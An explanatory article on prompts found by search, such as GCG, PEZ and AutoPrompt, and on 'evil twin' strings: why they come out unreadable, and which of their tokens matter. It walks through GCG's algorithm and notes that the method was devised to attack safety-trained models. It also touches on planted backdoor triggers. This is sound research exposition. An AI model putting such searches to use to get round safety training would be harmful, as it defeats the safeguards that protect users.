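# Why searched prompt triggers are often unreadable, and the case for translating them into natural language

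## What is a searched prompt trigger and how is it found?

A searched prompt trigger (searched trigger for short) is a string that an algorithm has found because it makes a language model produce a chosen output or behaviour. A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes what text is likely to follow it. People mostly write prompts in ordinary language, but an algorithm can write them too. To find a trigger, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary string, changes it one piece at a time, and keeps the changes that make the chosen output more likely. The output can be harmless, such as the name of a city or the label "positive" for a film review.

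Many searched triggers work as well as anything a person would write, and many are unreadable. Names for them include "autoprompt" and "optimised prompt". Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) call them "pseudoprompts" in *BAYESPROMPT*. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use "evil twin" for a garbled string that reproduces the effect of a particular readable prompt.

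### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, word fragments, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama, a family of open models from Meta, has 32,000 entries, many of which are not English. Melamed and colleagues ran Llama's tokenizer over a body of English text and removed the tokens that never appeared, about 15,000 in all.

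The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers learned in training. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors, and it produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

The probability of a longer answer follows by multiplication. Write q for the prompt and a for the answer, with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. Then

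P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × P(a₃|q, a₁, a₂) × …

Suppose the answer is "Lisbon" and the tokenizer splits it into "Lis" and "bon". If the model gives "Lis" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, and "bon" a probability of 0.8 after that, P(a|q) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Searches usually minimize the negative logarithm of this probability, −log P(a|q), which serves as the loss. With natural logarithms, which all these examples use, the loss here is 0.92. An answer that is certain has a loss of 0, and an answer with one chance in a thousand has a loss of 6.9.

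Finding a trigger therefore means finding the string q of a fixed length that has the smallest loss for the chosen answer. The search changes the prompt and leaves the model fixed. Trying every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Besides the loss, which measures what a prompt does, researchers measure how probable the prompt itself is as text. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per token. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, here 4. One can read it as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, on average.

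In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the open model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token snippets from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The mean was 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40), and the standard deviation was 1.1. They treat any cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as within the normal range. They also searched for prompts that didn't contain the word "dog" but made it the most likely next word. Their most effective result, a string that begins "canine reading Bh triv", had a perplexity of 18,840.

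KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two prompts by the outputs they cause. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2 after prompt A, and gives each answer 0.5 after prompt B. The divergence of B from A is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19.

If both prompts led to the same probabilities, the result would be zero. The measure is not symmetric, so starting from B instead of A gives a different result, 0.22.

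When a prompt produces whole paragraphs, there are too many possible outputs to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimate the divergence from a sample. They draw outputs d₁ to dₙ from the model under the original prompt p* and average log P(d|p*) − log P(d|p) over them. The values are much larger than in the toy example because the differences add up over many tokens. For "Describe the star formation process.", a readable paraphrase by GPT-4, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3, while a garbled string from their search had a divergence of 4.4.

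Only the second term in that difference contains p, so finding the prompt with the lowest estimated divergence means minimising −log P(d|p), summed over the sampled outputs. This is the same loss as before, with a batch of sampled texts in place of a single answer, so the same algorithm can be used for both.

### Hard and soft prompts, searched and planted triggers

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it into any model. A soft prompt is a series of vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings. These vectors need not match any token, so nobody can type them. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that a soft prompt also cannot be reused on another model, because embeddings differ between models in dimension and meaning.

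Soft prompts are easy to improve because their vectors can shift by tiny amounts, which lets ordinary gradient descent work on them. The tokens in a hard prompt can only be swapped for other tokens, and this restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. On a task of sorting news items into four topics with the 2019 model GPT-2 Large, Wen and colleagues reached 92.8% accuracy with a soft prompt and 77.1% with their best ten-token hard prompts. Replacing each vector of a finished soft prompt with the nearest real token tends to remove most of the prompt's effect.

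In the literature on model security, "trigger" can also mean a planted trigger, which is an input pattern that somebody trained a model to react to with a hidden behaviour, also called a backdoor. A planted trigger exists before anyone looks for it. Searched triggers don't require this kind of tampering, because the search algorithm exploits reactions the model already has. The two are easy to confuse because the same algorithms can also search for planted triggers.

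### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The most widely used search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. Tokens can't change slightly, because there is nothing between one vocabulary entry and the next, so GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same row as looking up the token. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026).

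One forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient then give a number for every vocabulary entry at every position in the prompt. If the number is g(a) for the current token and g(b) for another token, the difference g(b) − g(a) estimates how the loss would change if b replaced a. For a ten-token prompt and Llama's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, these two passes give estimates for about 320,000 possible swaps.

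The estimates are rough, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a string of n tokens, often a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest gradient values.
4. Make a batch of candidates. Each is a copy of the current string with one token, at a randomly drawn position, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
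5. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
6. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 2, until a set number of rounds is over.

Thompson and colleagues, whose method extends GCG, shortlisted 512 tokens for each position in a 12-token prompt, which allows 6,144 swaps. They ran 300 rounds and computed the true score of only 32 swaps per prompt in each round.

Here is one round by hand. All numbers in it are invented. The vocabulary has six tokens, the prompt is "lamp river seven", and the target answer is "Lisbon", this time as a single token. The model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.001, so the loss is 6.91. Step 2 produces these gradient values:

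| Position (token now in place) | lamp | river | seven | tram | capital | `}}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lamp) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 (river) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 (seven) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.6 |

With k = 2, the shortlist is "tram" and "capital" for the first position, "capital" and `}}` for the second, and `}}` and "capital" for the third. That makes six possible swaps, of which the algorithm draws four at random and tests them:

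| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | True probability of "Lisbon" | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| tram river seven | −1.1 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| lamp capital seven | −1.2 | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| lamp `}}` seven | −0.9 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| lamp river `}}` | −1.6 | 0.0008 | 7.13 |

The swap with the best estimate actually increases the loss. Step 5 matters because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a swap replaces one token with another. "lamp `}}` seven" has the lowest loss, so the next round starts from there with fresh gradients. A person would have picked "capital" because it is related to Lisbon, but the loss doesn't measure relatedness, and `}}` gives a lower loss.

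The search changes one token at a time and always takes the best available candidate, so it can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even though much better strings exist. Thompson and colleagues report that this often happens with GCG and their extension of it. When they ran the extension on one neuron of Pythia-12B from 60 different random starts, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run is weak evidence of how strong a trigger can be.

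In that experiment the target was a value inside the model, and any quantity with a usable gradient can replace −log P(a|q). A common choice is a latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activation vector from a few directions in a large set. Each direction is called a latent and often corresponds to one recognisable concept. Cardoso and colleagues search for prompts that activate a given latent as strongly as possible, and the benchmark *ContextBench* (2025) includes 205 latents from two families of open models as targets for this kind of search.

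### PEZ: continuous vectors, real tokens

Wen and colleagues use a different algorithm, called PEZ after the phrase "hard prompts made easy". It stores a continuous vector for each position, as in a soft prompt. In each round, it finds the real token whose embedding is nearest to each vector, computes the loss and gradient for those tokens, and applies the gradient to the stored vectors. After the last round, it outputs the nearest tokens as the hard prompt.

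PEZ keeps two versions of the prompt so that small steps in the same direction can add up. In a one-dimensional example, again with invented numbers, token A is at 0, token B is at 1, and each gradient step moves the vector 0.2 towards B. A method that snaps to the nearest token after every step moves from 0 to 0.2, returns to 0, and never reaches B. PEZ stores 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, and at 0.6 the nearest token is B. PEZ also computes each gradient using real tokens, so it never optimises for vectors that don't correspond to any token.

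PEZ improved modestly on snapping at every step. It scored 77.1% on the news task, compared with 74.4%, and the two methods were within a point of each other on film reviews. The prompts it found were also unreadable. One prompt for sorting film reviews, from a run that included a mild penalty on unnatural text, was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." Prompts found with these settings averaged 88% accuracy, compared with 81% for the bare template.

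Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared the two algorithms directly by using each to search for ten-token prompts that would lead a small Llama model to the answers to 371 quiz-style questions. Many of GCG's prompts made the answer far more likely than the original question did, while PEZ's prompts made it about as likely as the question did.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The gradient estimate that GCG relies on comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. Each such edit works for only one text. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the South African township of Soweto moved a classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

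Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would work in front of any text. Their search starts with the word "the" repeated and changes the words to lower the average loss over batches of examples. It found "zoning tapping fiennes" when obvious sentiment words were excluded. Adding these words before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

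Earlier searches aimed to cause errors, but *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the technique to draw out what a model already knows. It also established the two-stage search that GCG later adopted, in which the gradient is used to shortlist candidates and the model's actual output is used to choose among them. For RoBERTa, the best string for judging film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", inserted between the review and a blank for the model to fill. It reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". The comparison somewhat favors the searched string because the method also chose which words in the blank counted as positive or negative, while the handwritten prompt was limited to "fantastic" and "terrible". Allowing three such words per label instead of one by itself raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points.

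All of these methods need a model's gradients, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually provide. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a small network to write the prompt token by token, and rewarded it according to how well the target model then did its task. These prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish too, so gradients cannot be the only cause of unreadable prompts. Many of the prompts kept much of their effect on other models.

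In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues followed with GCG, which they devised to attack safety-trained models. It draws its candidates from all positions at once, while AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. Researchers now also use GCG to find strings that imitate ordinary prompts, as with the evil twins, or to study what searched triggers consist of. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) did the latter in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, running GCG on 17 open models and a small one of their own.

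One of the quiz-style questions that Nando Tezoh and colleagues used asks where a game between the Baylor and Vanderbilt college teams is taking place. The answer is "Houston, Texas". Starting from random tokens, GCG found a string that draws the same answer from the model. It mentions no game, no team and no city, and its one familiar English word is "relocated":

`'uckets cole學院 relocated परम struщё )을 ::`

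## Why does the search end in unreadable strings?

GCG kept the string containing "relocated" because it made "Houston, Texas" a likely answer. The loss, −log P(a|q), depends only on that likelihood, so it doesn't penalize mixing Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Korean fragments or reward normal English. Thompson and colleagues explained in 2024 that fluent text is a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, and that nothing in the objective keeps the search there.

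This is the main explanation, but it is incomplete. In the evil-twins experiments, the search ends in gibberish even though a readable prompt has the lowest loss.

### The missing prior

In August 2026, Nando Tezoh and colleagues put the explanation in terms of Bayesian inference. Someone who sees the answer "Lisbon" and tries to guess the question should consider how well each candidate question leads to "Lisbon", but also how likely anyone is to write that question in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

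P(q|a) = P(a|q) × P(q) / P(a)

The left side, called the posterior, is the probability that the prompt was q, given that the answer was a. P(a|q) is the likelihood, which GCG already maximises. P(q) is the prior, the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. A language model can compute it in the same way as the probability of an answer. P(a) is the same for every candidate and can't affect their ranking. The most probable prompt is therefore the one that minimises

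−log P(a|q) − log P(q).

The usual search minimises only −log P(a|q). This amounts to assuming that all strings of a given length are equally probable as prompts, so "What is the capital of Portugal?" is no more likely than gibberish of the same length. Nando Tezoh and colleagues call the search without a prior ill-posed, a mathematical term for problems whose conditions don't determine a single solution.

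Even when all the candidate prompts are readable, several can make the same target likely, so likelihood alone can fail to identify a single prompt. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which uses the same Bayesian framing to train a model that writes prompts, gives the target "over the lazy dog" as an example. Both "The quick brown fox jumps" and a prompt that asks the model to repeat the target make those words likely.

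An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the prior. Two candidate prompts for the answer "Lisbon" have ten tokens each. The readable one averages 4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), and the garbled one averages 10, close to the 9.8 of the "canine reading Bh triv" string.

| Candidate prompt | Probability of "Lisbon" | Loss from the answer | Loss from the prior | Sum |
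|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the capital of Portugal? It is | 0.60 | 0.51 | 40 | 40.51 |
| `}} tram capital Tejo :: seven Port lamp fado (` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 100 | 100.05 |

The garbled string makes "Lisbon" 1.6 times as likely, so it scores higher on the answer alone. But it is about 10²⁶ times less probable as text, so it scores far lower once the prior is included.

The prior can also be too strong. Suppose a stock phrase of ten tokens averages only 2 nats per token and gives "Lisbon" a probability of one in a million. Its sum is 20 + 13.8 = 33.8, which beats both candidates, although the phrase has nothing to do with Lisbon. The prior dominates because it is summed over ten tokens, while the answer in this example has only one. In practice, searches that include a fluency term multiply it by an adjustable weight.

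Thompson and colleagues' prompts for the word "dog" show how much effect a search can gain by giving up fluency. The prompt "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" is odd but partly readable, with a perplexity of 208, and it made "dog" about 26 times as likely as the next-best word. The far less fluent "canine reading Bh triv" string raised the ratio to about 100. A search that optimizes only for the effect will choose the second string, and would do so even if the gain were tiny.

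### Counting readable and garbled strings

A rough count shows how badly outnumbered readable prompts are. It is an illustration and not a measurement.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, ten-token strings. We can estimate how many are fluent by counting those that average at most 4 nats per token, slightly above the 3.7 that Thompson and colleagues measured for snippets of the Pile. A ten-token string at this limit has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The probabilities of all ten-token strings sum to 1, so at most e⁴⁰ of them, about 2 × 10¹⁷, can be at least this probable.

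That leaves about 4 × 10²⁹ garbled strings for every fluent one, so most solutions are readable only if fluent strings work more than about 4 × 10²⁹ times as often as garbled ones. Even if one fluent string in a thousand led to "Lisbon", which is far too generous an assumption, there would be as many garbled solutions as fluent ones if one garbled string in 4 × 10³² worked.

The result doesn't depend much on where the limit lies. At 6 nats per token, the most that Thompson and colleagues accept as normal, there are at most 10²⁶ fluent strings, and garbled ones still outnumber them by about 10²¹ to one. With a limit of 4 nats per token, each token added to the prompt multiplies the imbalance by about 900.

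None of this shows that garbled solutions exist, so that has to be tested by experiment. If models gave useless output after every garbled string, the number of such strings would be irrelevant, and a search would find a readable prompt or nothing. The count also treats all solutions as equally easy to find, while GCG follows the loss from one string to the next.

### Evil twins

The best-known experiments are those of Melamed and colleagues in *Prompts have evil twins*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They took 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chat models, and used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. For each prompt they did the following:

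1. They sampled 100 outputs from the model under the original prompt.
2. They ran GCG to find the string that makes those 100 outputs most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood: of all possible causes, choose the one under which the observed data would have been least surprising.
3. For comparison, they showed the outputs to GPT-4 and asked for readable prompts that could have produced them.
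4. They estimated the KL divergence of each result from the original prompt.

GCG never saw the original, and neither did GPT-4. Both had to work from the outputs. In the star-formation example given earlier and in two others, the garbled string came much closer to the original than GPT-4's reconstruction did:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's reconstruction | KL | Garbled string | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
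| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect` | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno` | 3.7 |
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | Can you share examples of widely accepted family values? | 9.0 | `letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily` | 2.2 |

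The garbled strings contain details that GPT-4 missed. The original prompt about soil asks for two ways, while GPT-4's version asks for general advice and adds a mention of a garden. The garbled string has "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two". The string about family values has "Five" and "common", both of which GPT-4 left out. GCG recovered much of what the prompts asked for, but not their grammar.

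For the family-values prompt, GCG started from GPT-4's grammatical question rather than from random tokens. The search lowered the divergence from 9.0 to 2.2 but garbled the question. The missing-prior argument predicts this result, because nothing in the loss favored readable text.

Across all 100 prompts, the starting point made a large difference. When GCG started from GPT-4's suggestion, its result beat that suggestion on 92 prompts. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4 on only 54, which is roughly a tie. The experiment shows that garbled strings can work about as well as readable ones when the search starts from arbitrary tokens, and better when it starts from a good sentence, but it doesn't show that they work better in general.

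GPT-4 was also a fairly weak baseline because it never tested its guesses against the model. Three of its suggestions for "When were atomic weapons first used?" had divergences of 6.3, 12.3 and 28.3. The garbled string that GCG found from an arbitrary start scored 7.5, better than two of these and worse than the third. A method that tested many readable candidates and kept the best would have been harder to beat.

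The original prompts are the strongest readable alternatives, since their divergence is zero by definition. They score better than the unpenalised garbled strings on all 100 prompts, whichever way GCG started. The missing prior can't be the whole explanation here, because a readable prompt already has a lower loss and the search fails to find it. The counting argument helps to explain this failure, because there is only one original and there may be an enormous number of garbled strings with divergence fairly close to zero.

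When the target is a single short answer, however, the garbled string can have a lower loss than the human question. GCG's string often made the answer more likely than the question did for Nando Tezoh and colleagues, and in those cases a better search would not help. Given a question such as "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", a model still assigns some probability to other answers, and a string optimised only to produce one name can remove that uncertainty.

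*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) provides some direct evidence that garbled solutions are numerous. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues searched for ten-token strings that make Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They removed the tokens that made no difference, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position, one position at a time. On average, 303 of the 10,000 tokens tried in a position left the continuation unchanged, so a string of seven or eight tokens has, on average, more than 2,000 variants that differ from it by one token and produce the same continuation. The median was only 15, so most of these variants come from a minority of easily replaced tokens.

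Effective short strings also exist for a wide range of targets. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of up to ten tokens that would force a particular next token when placed before a Wikipedia excerpt. With three open models, they made the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model had considered most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Strings of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These success rates include both readable and unreadable strings, and they are lower bounds because a failed search doesn't prove that no string exists.

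### Do newer models behave the same way?

Vicuna-7B is now an old model. Melamed and colleagues got similar results with Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2B on prompts about writing code, but those models date from 2023 and early 2024.

In the broadest replication, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and two colleagues from the same team ran the evil-twins search on 17 open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They used 1,200 prompts from four datasets, gave the search up to 500 rounds for each, and kept only strings with a divergence of 10 or less. That left between 532 and 1,156 strings per model, or 44% to 96%. Garbled near-equivalents are therefore common in newer models, although the search often fails. GCG needs so much computation that the largest model tested had 3 billion parameters. The study also didn't repeat the comparison with GPT-4's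 reconstructions, so the evidence that garbled strings beat readable guesses still comes only from the older models.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from larger models in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short passages, choosing the strings from which two 7-billion-parameter models could best reconstruct the original wording. Then they gave the garbled passages to other models and asked questions about the passages in plain English. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of easy arithmetic problems.

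The search started from the passage's own words in random order, with exclamation marks mixed in. A model might be able to answer from those words alone, so Duan and colleagues measured accuracy on the shuffled text as well:

| Model and task | Natural text | Garbled text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, invented facts | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 88% | 61% |
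| Llama-3-70B, arithmetic | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 95% | 53% | 25% |

The search added something that the shuffled words lacked, and larger models could use it. But they also lost a good deal, especially in arithmetic, where the relations between the numbers matter. These strings are only partial substitutes for the original text, at least for models that weren't used to optimise them.

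The most recent of these experiments, by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. None of these studies ran the search on a model close to the size of today's leading systems.

### Fixed length, single-token edits and training

GCG replaces tokens but never adds or removes any, so if seven tokens are enough to produce the target, a ten-token string still has to fill the other three slots. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73% of their ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B without changing the output. They also noticed that longer strings only had more unnecessary tokens, while shorter strings were usually not enough to produce the target. Fixed length therefore explains some of the unreadability, but not all of it, because the strings were still ungrammatical after the deletions.

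Changing one token at a time probably matters more. Suppose a prompt contains "New York" and would work better with "Los Angeles". A single swap can produce only "Los York" or "New Angeles", and both are likely to be worse than either city. The search would have to accept a worse prompt before it could reach the better one. Many words in ordinary sentences depend on each other in this way.

Several teams have measured how easily such searches get stuck. Cardoso and colleagues, who look for prompts that activate SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, found that the starting string strongly affected whether GCG succeeded. Prompts optimised in parallel for the same latent often ended with very different losses. Their method builds starting strings from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success can't displace the others. Thompson and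 colleagues get around the problem by discarding all but one of their prompts every 30 rounds. Ten rounds later, the new set is usually better than the old one.

These findings concern the strength of the effect. They don't by themselves explain why the strings are unreadable, because a search can also get stuck on a readable prompt. A search that gets stuck stays near its starting point, and most searches start from random tokens. In the evil-twins experiments, one prompt asked for the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". When GCG started from GPT-4's nearly perfect reconstruction of that prompt, which had a divergence of 1.2, it returned the reconstruction unchanged. When it started from an arbitrary string, it ended at a divergence of 36.8.

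Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a penalty for improbable text, −log P(q), to GCG's loss. This fixed the objective, but when the search started from random tokens, it still produced gibberish such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The results were far more fluent when the same search started from a question written by a language model. The loss was identical, so the difference must come from the search.

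A likely reason is that the prior gives the search little guidance when the surrounding tokens are nonsense. The probability of a word depends on the words before it, and after "}} lamp ::" hardly any word is likely. Replacing one random token with a sensible one therefore improves the prior very little until its neighbours also make sense. The experiment shows that the starting point matters, but it doesn't test this explanation. Melamed and colleagues suggest changing several tokens at once and letting the prompt's length vary, but they didn't try either in the evil-twins work.

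One conjecture is that models respond to garbled strings in such specific ways because training does little to shape those responses. A language model learns by predicting the next token in text that people wrote, where such strings almost never occur. The model therefore never learns to treat them as meaningless, and the search can exploit whatever response results. In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues also conjecture that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because models have had less training on them.

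Duan and colleagues found that two models without chat training, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, still answered 38% and 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the natural ones. So chat training isn't what makes a model respond to garbled text. Testing the conjecture properly would require training a model to give neutral output after garbled strings and then repeating the search, which none of these studies did.

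Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude instead that garbled prompts work through the same simplified processing that models apply to normal text. They deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in both garbled strings and ordinary sentences, and the effects were similar.

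## Which parts of an unreadable trigger does the model respond to?

The tests behind that conclusion also show what individual tokens contribute. Rakotonirina and colleagues released *Evil twins are not that evil* in December 2024 and published a revised version in November 2025. The main experiments use 208 ten-token triggers for Pythia-6.9B, with replications on five other open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters.

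To create the triggers, the researchers had the model continue unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable next token. They dropped any continuation that resembled the original text, because the model might have memorised it. They then used GCG to search for ten tokens that lead to exactly the same continuation. They kept only the successful searches, so the findings apply to triggers that work perfectly on the model they were made for.

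### Deleting and replacing tokens

The deletion test removes one token at a time and checks whether the continuation stays the same, word for word. If it does, the test repeats on the shorter string until any further deletion would change the output. The test shortened 73% of the triggers, by 2.6 tokens on average. One trigger for the smaller Pythia-1.4B begins with "Scott Brock" and ends with "Lisa put", and the model continues with "the finishing touches on the cover." The name Scott Brock is prunable, meaning that deleting it doesn't change the continuation.

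In the replications, 60% of triggers contained at least one unnecessary token for Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and 86% did for Pythia-12B. The figure was 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one model with chat training. This result comes from a single model and 104 triggers, but it is a reason not to assume that triggers for chat models, which most people use, contain as many unnecessary tokens.

Whether a token is prunable seems to depend mostly on the string around it. In the earlier version of the study, which used Pythia-1.4B, the team inserted three random tokens into ordinary passages, taken either from a list that the deletion test had always removed or from a list that it had never removed. They compared the model's continuation with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The score was 0.40 with the always-removed tokens and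 0.37 with the never-removed ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so the always-removed tokens disrupted the continuation almost as much as the others.

The last token of a trigger can almost never be pruned. It comes directly before the continuation and usually fits it grammatically, as "put" fits "the finishing touches". For Pythia-1.4B, most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the triggers never occur in the Pile, the model's training text. But pairs made of a trigger's last token and the continuation's first token are about as frequent there as pairs in normal text. In 11% of cases, the trigger's last token was the same as the last token of the original Wikipedia passage, which the search had no access to.

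In the replacement test described earlier, 76.4% of the tokens left after pruning had at least one substitute, out of 10,000 tried, that kept the continuation the same. Some tokens, which the study treats as key tokens, have only a few such substitutes, and these tend to be similar in meaning. Others, called fillers, have to be present, but they have many substitutes with little in common, so it hardly matters which token is used.

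| Kind of token | If deleted | If replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The continuation almost always changes | Almost no substitute works |
| Prunable token | The continuation stays the same | Not tested, because pruning comes first |
| Key token | The continuation changes | Few substitutes work, mostly with related meanings |
| Filler | The continuation changes | Many unrelated substitutes work |

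Key tokens and fillers differ in degree. Word fragments, numbers and common surnames such as Smith and Brown most often work as substitutes in filler positions. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that some positions need a number or a name, but no particular one.

To check whether people can recognise the tokens that matter, the four authors also labelled tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. The median number of harmless substitutes was 2 for tokens they labelled important and, according to the paper's text, 15 for the rest. A table in the appendix gives 35 for the rest, and 15 is the median for all tokens together, so the text probably understates the difference. But tokens labelled important had 163 substitutes on average, so the authors labelled some tokens important even though a great many others would have worked just as well.

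The annotators knew the hypothesis and saw the continuation next to the trigger. One trigger contains "Greece" and "Catholics" and ends in "independently", and the model continues with "from the Greek Orthodox Church." It is easy to see why "Greece" matters after reading the continuation. Predicting the continuation from the trigger alone would be harder, and the study didn't test whether annotators could do it.

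### One trigger, token by token

The following trigger still has all ten tokens after the deletion test, so none of them is prunable:

`crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively`

Pythia-6.9B continues it with ", as if they were a single bird." The roles of "feather" and "Several" in the table come from replacements that Rakotonirina and colleagues report. The other roles are guesses based on the string and the general findings.

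| Token | Role |
|---|---|
| collectively | Last token, which leads naturally into ", as if they were a single" |
| feather | Key token: with "bands" in its place, the continuation ends in "band" instead of "bird" and is otherwise unchanged |
| Several | Apparently a filler: with "Accordingly" in its place, the continuation is the same |
| 517 | Probably a filler, like many numbers |
| chant | Perhaps a key token, because people chant in unison |
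| panels, have | Perhaps a source of the plural "they" |
| crosses, Footnote, accidentally | No visible connection to the output |

Such guesses can be wrong. An adverb with no plural meaning works as well as "several", even though "several" seems like the obvious reason for "they were".

Key tokens also depend on each other. Another trigger, after pruning, is "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", which the model continues with "to sell it to pay off her debts." If a pair of brackets replaces "creditors", the continuation no longer mentions debts and is instead about taking a break from work and going for a walk. If "Im" replaces "Anne", the painting goes to a wealthy collector and the continuation again doesn't mention debts, even though "creditors" is still there, so "creditors" isn't enough on its own to produce them.

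Some replacements have a neat, local effect, as with "feather". One trigger contains "Phoenix" and ends in "effectively", and the model continues it by describing the city as the largest in Arizona. When "Toronto" replaces "Phoenix", the model describes the city as the largest in Canada. The team looked for this pattern in all replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, which were about 3% of the total. In 59% of them, the substitute was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. The same was true of the original token in 48%. The tendency is weak, and the examples make it look stronger than it is.

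### Word order

The order of a trigger's tokens matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues expected all tokens except the last to work roughly like keywords, whose order is irrelevant, and tested this by shuffling the pruned triggers. When they shuffled all the tokens, the average BLEU score against the original continuation was 0.03. When they left the last token in place, it was 0.06, which is slightly better, but almost none of the original continuation remained in either case.

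One reason may be that shuffling splits words made up of several tokens. The triggers also have some natural order. Where two neighbouring tokens occur together in the Pile in either order, the trigger has them in the more common order in 60.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Earlier work on other kinds of triggers mostly agrees. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, shuffled five-token AutoPrompt strings for retrieving facts and always saw a large drop in accuracy. The results for evil twins, as Rakotonirina and colleagues summarise them, vary by model family. The garbled strings were more robust to shuffling than the natural prompts in some families, less robust in others, and equally robust in still others.

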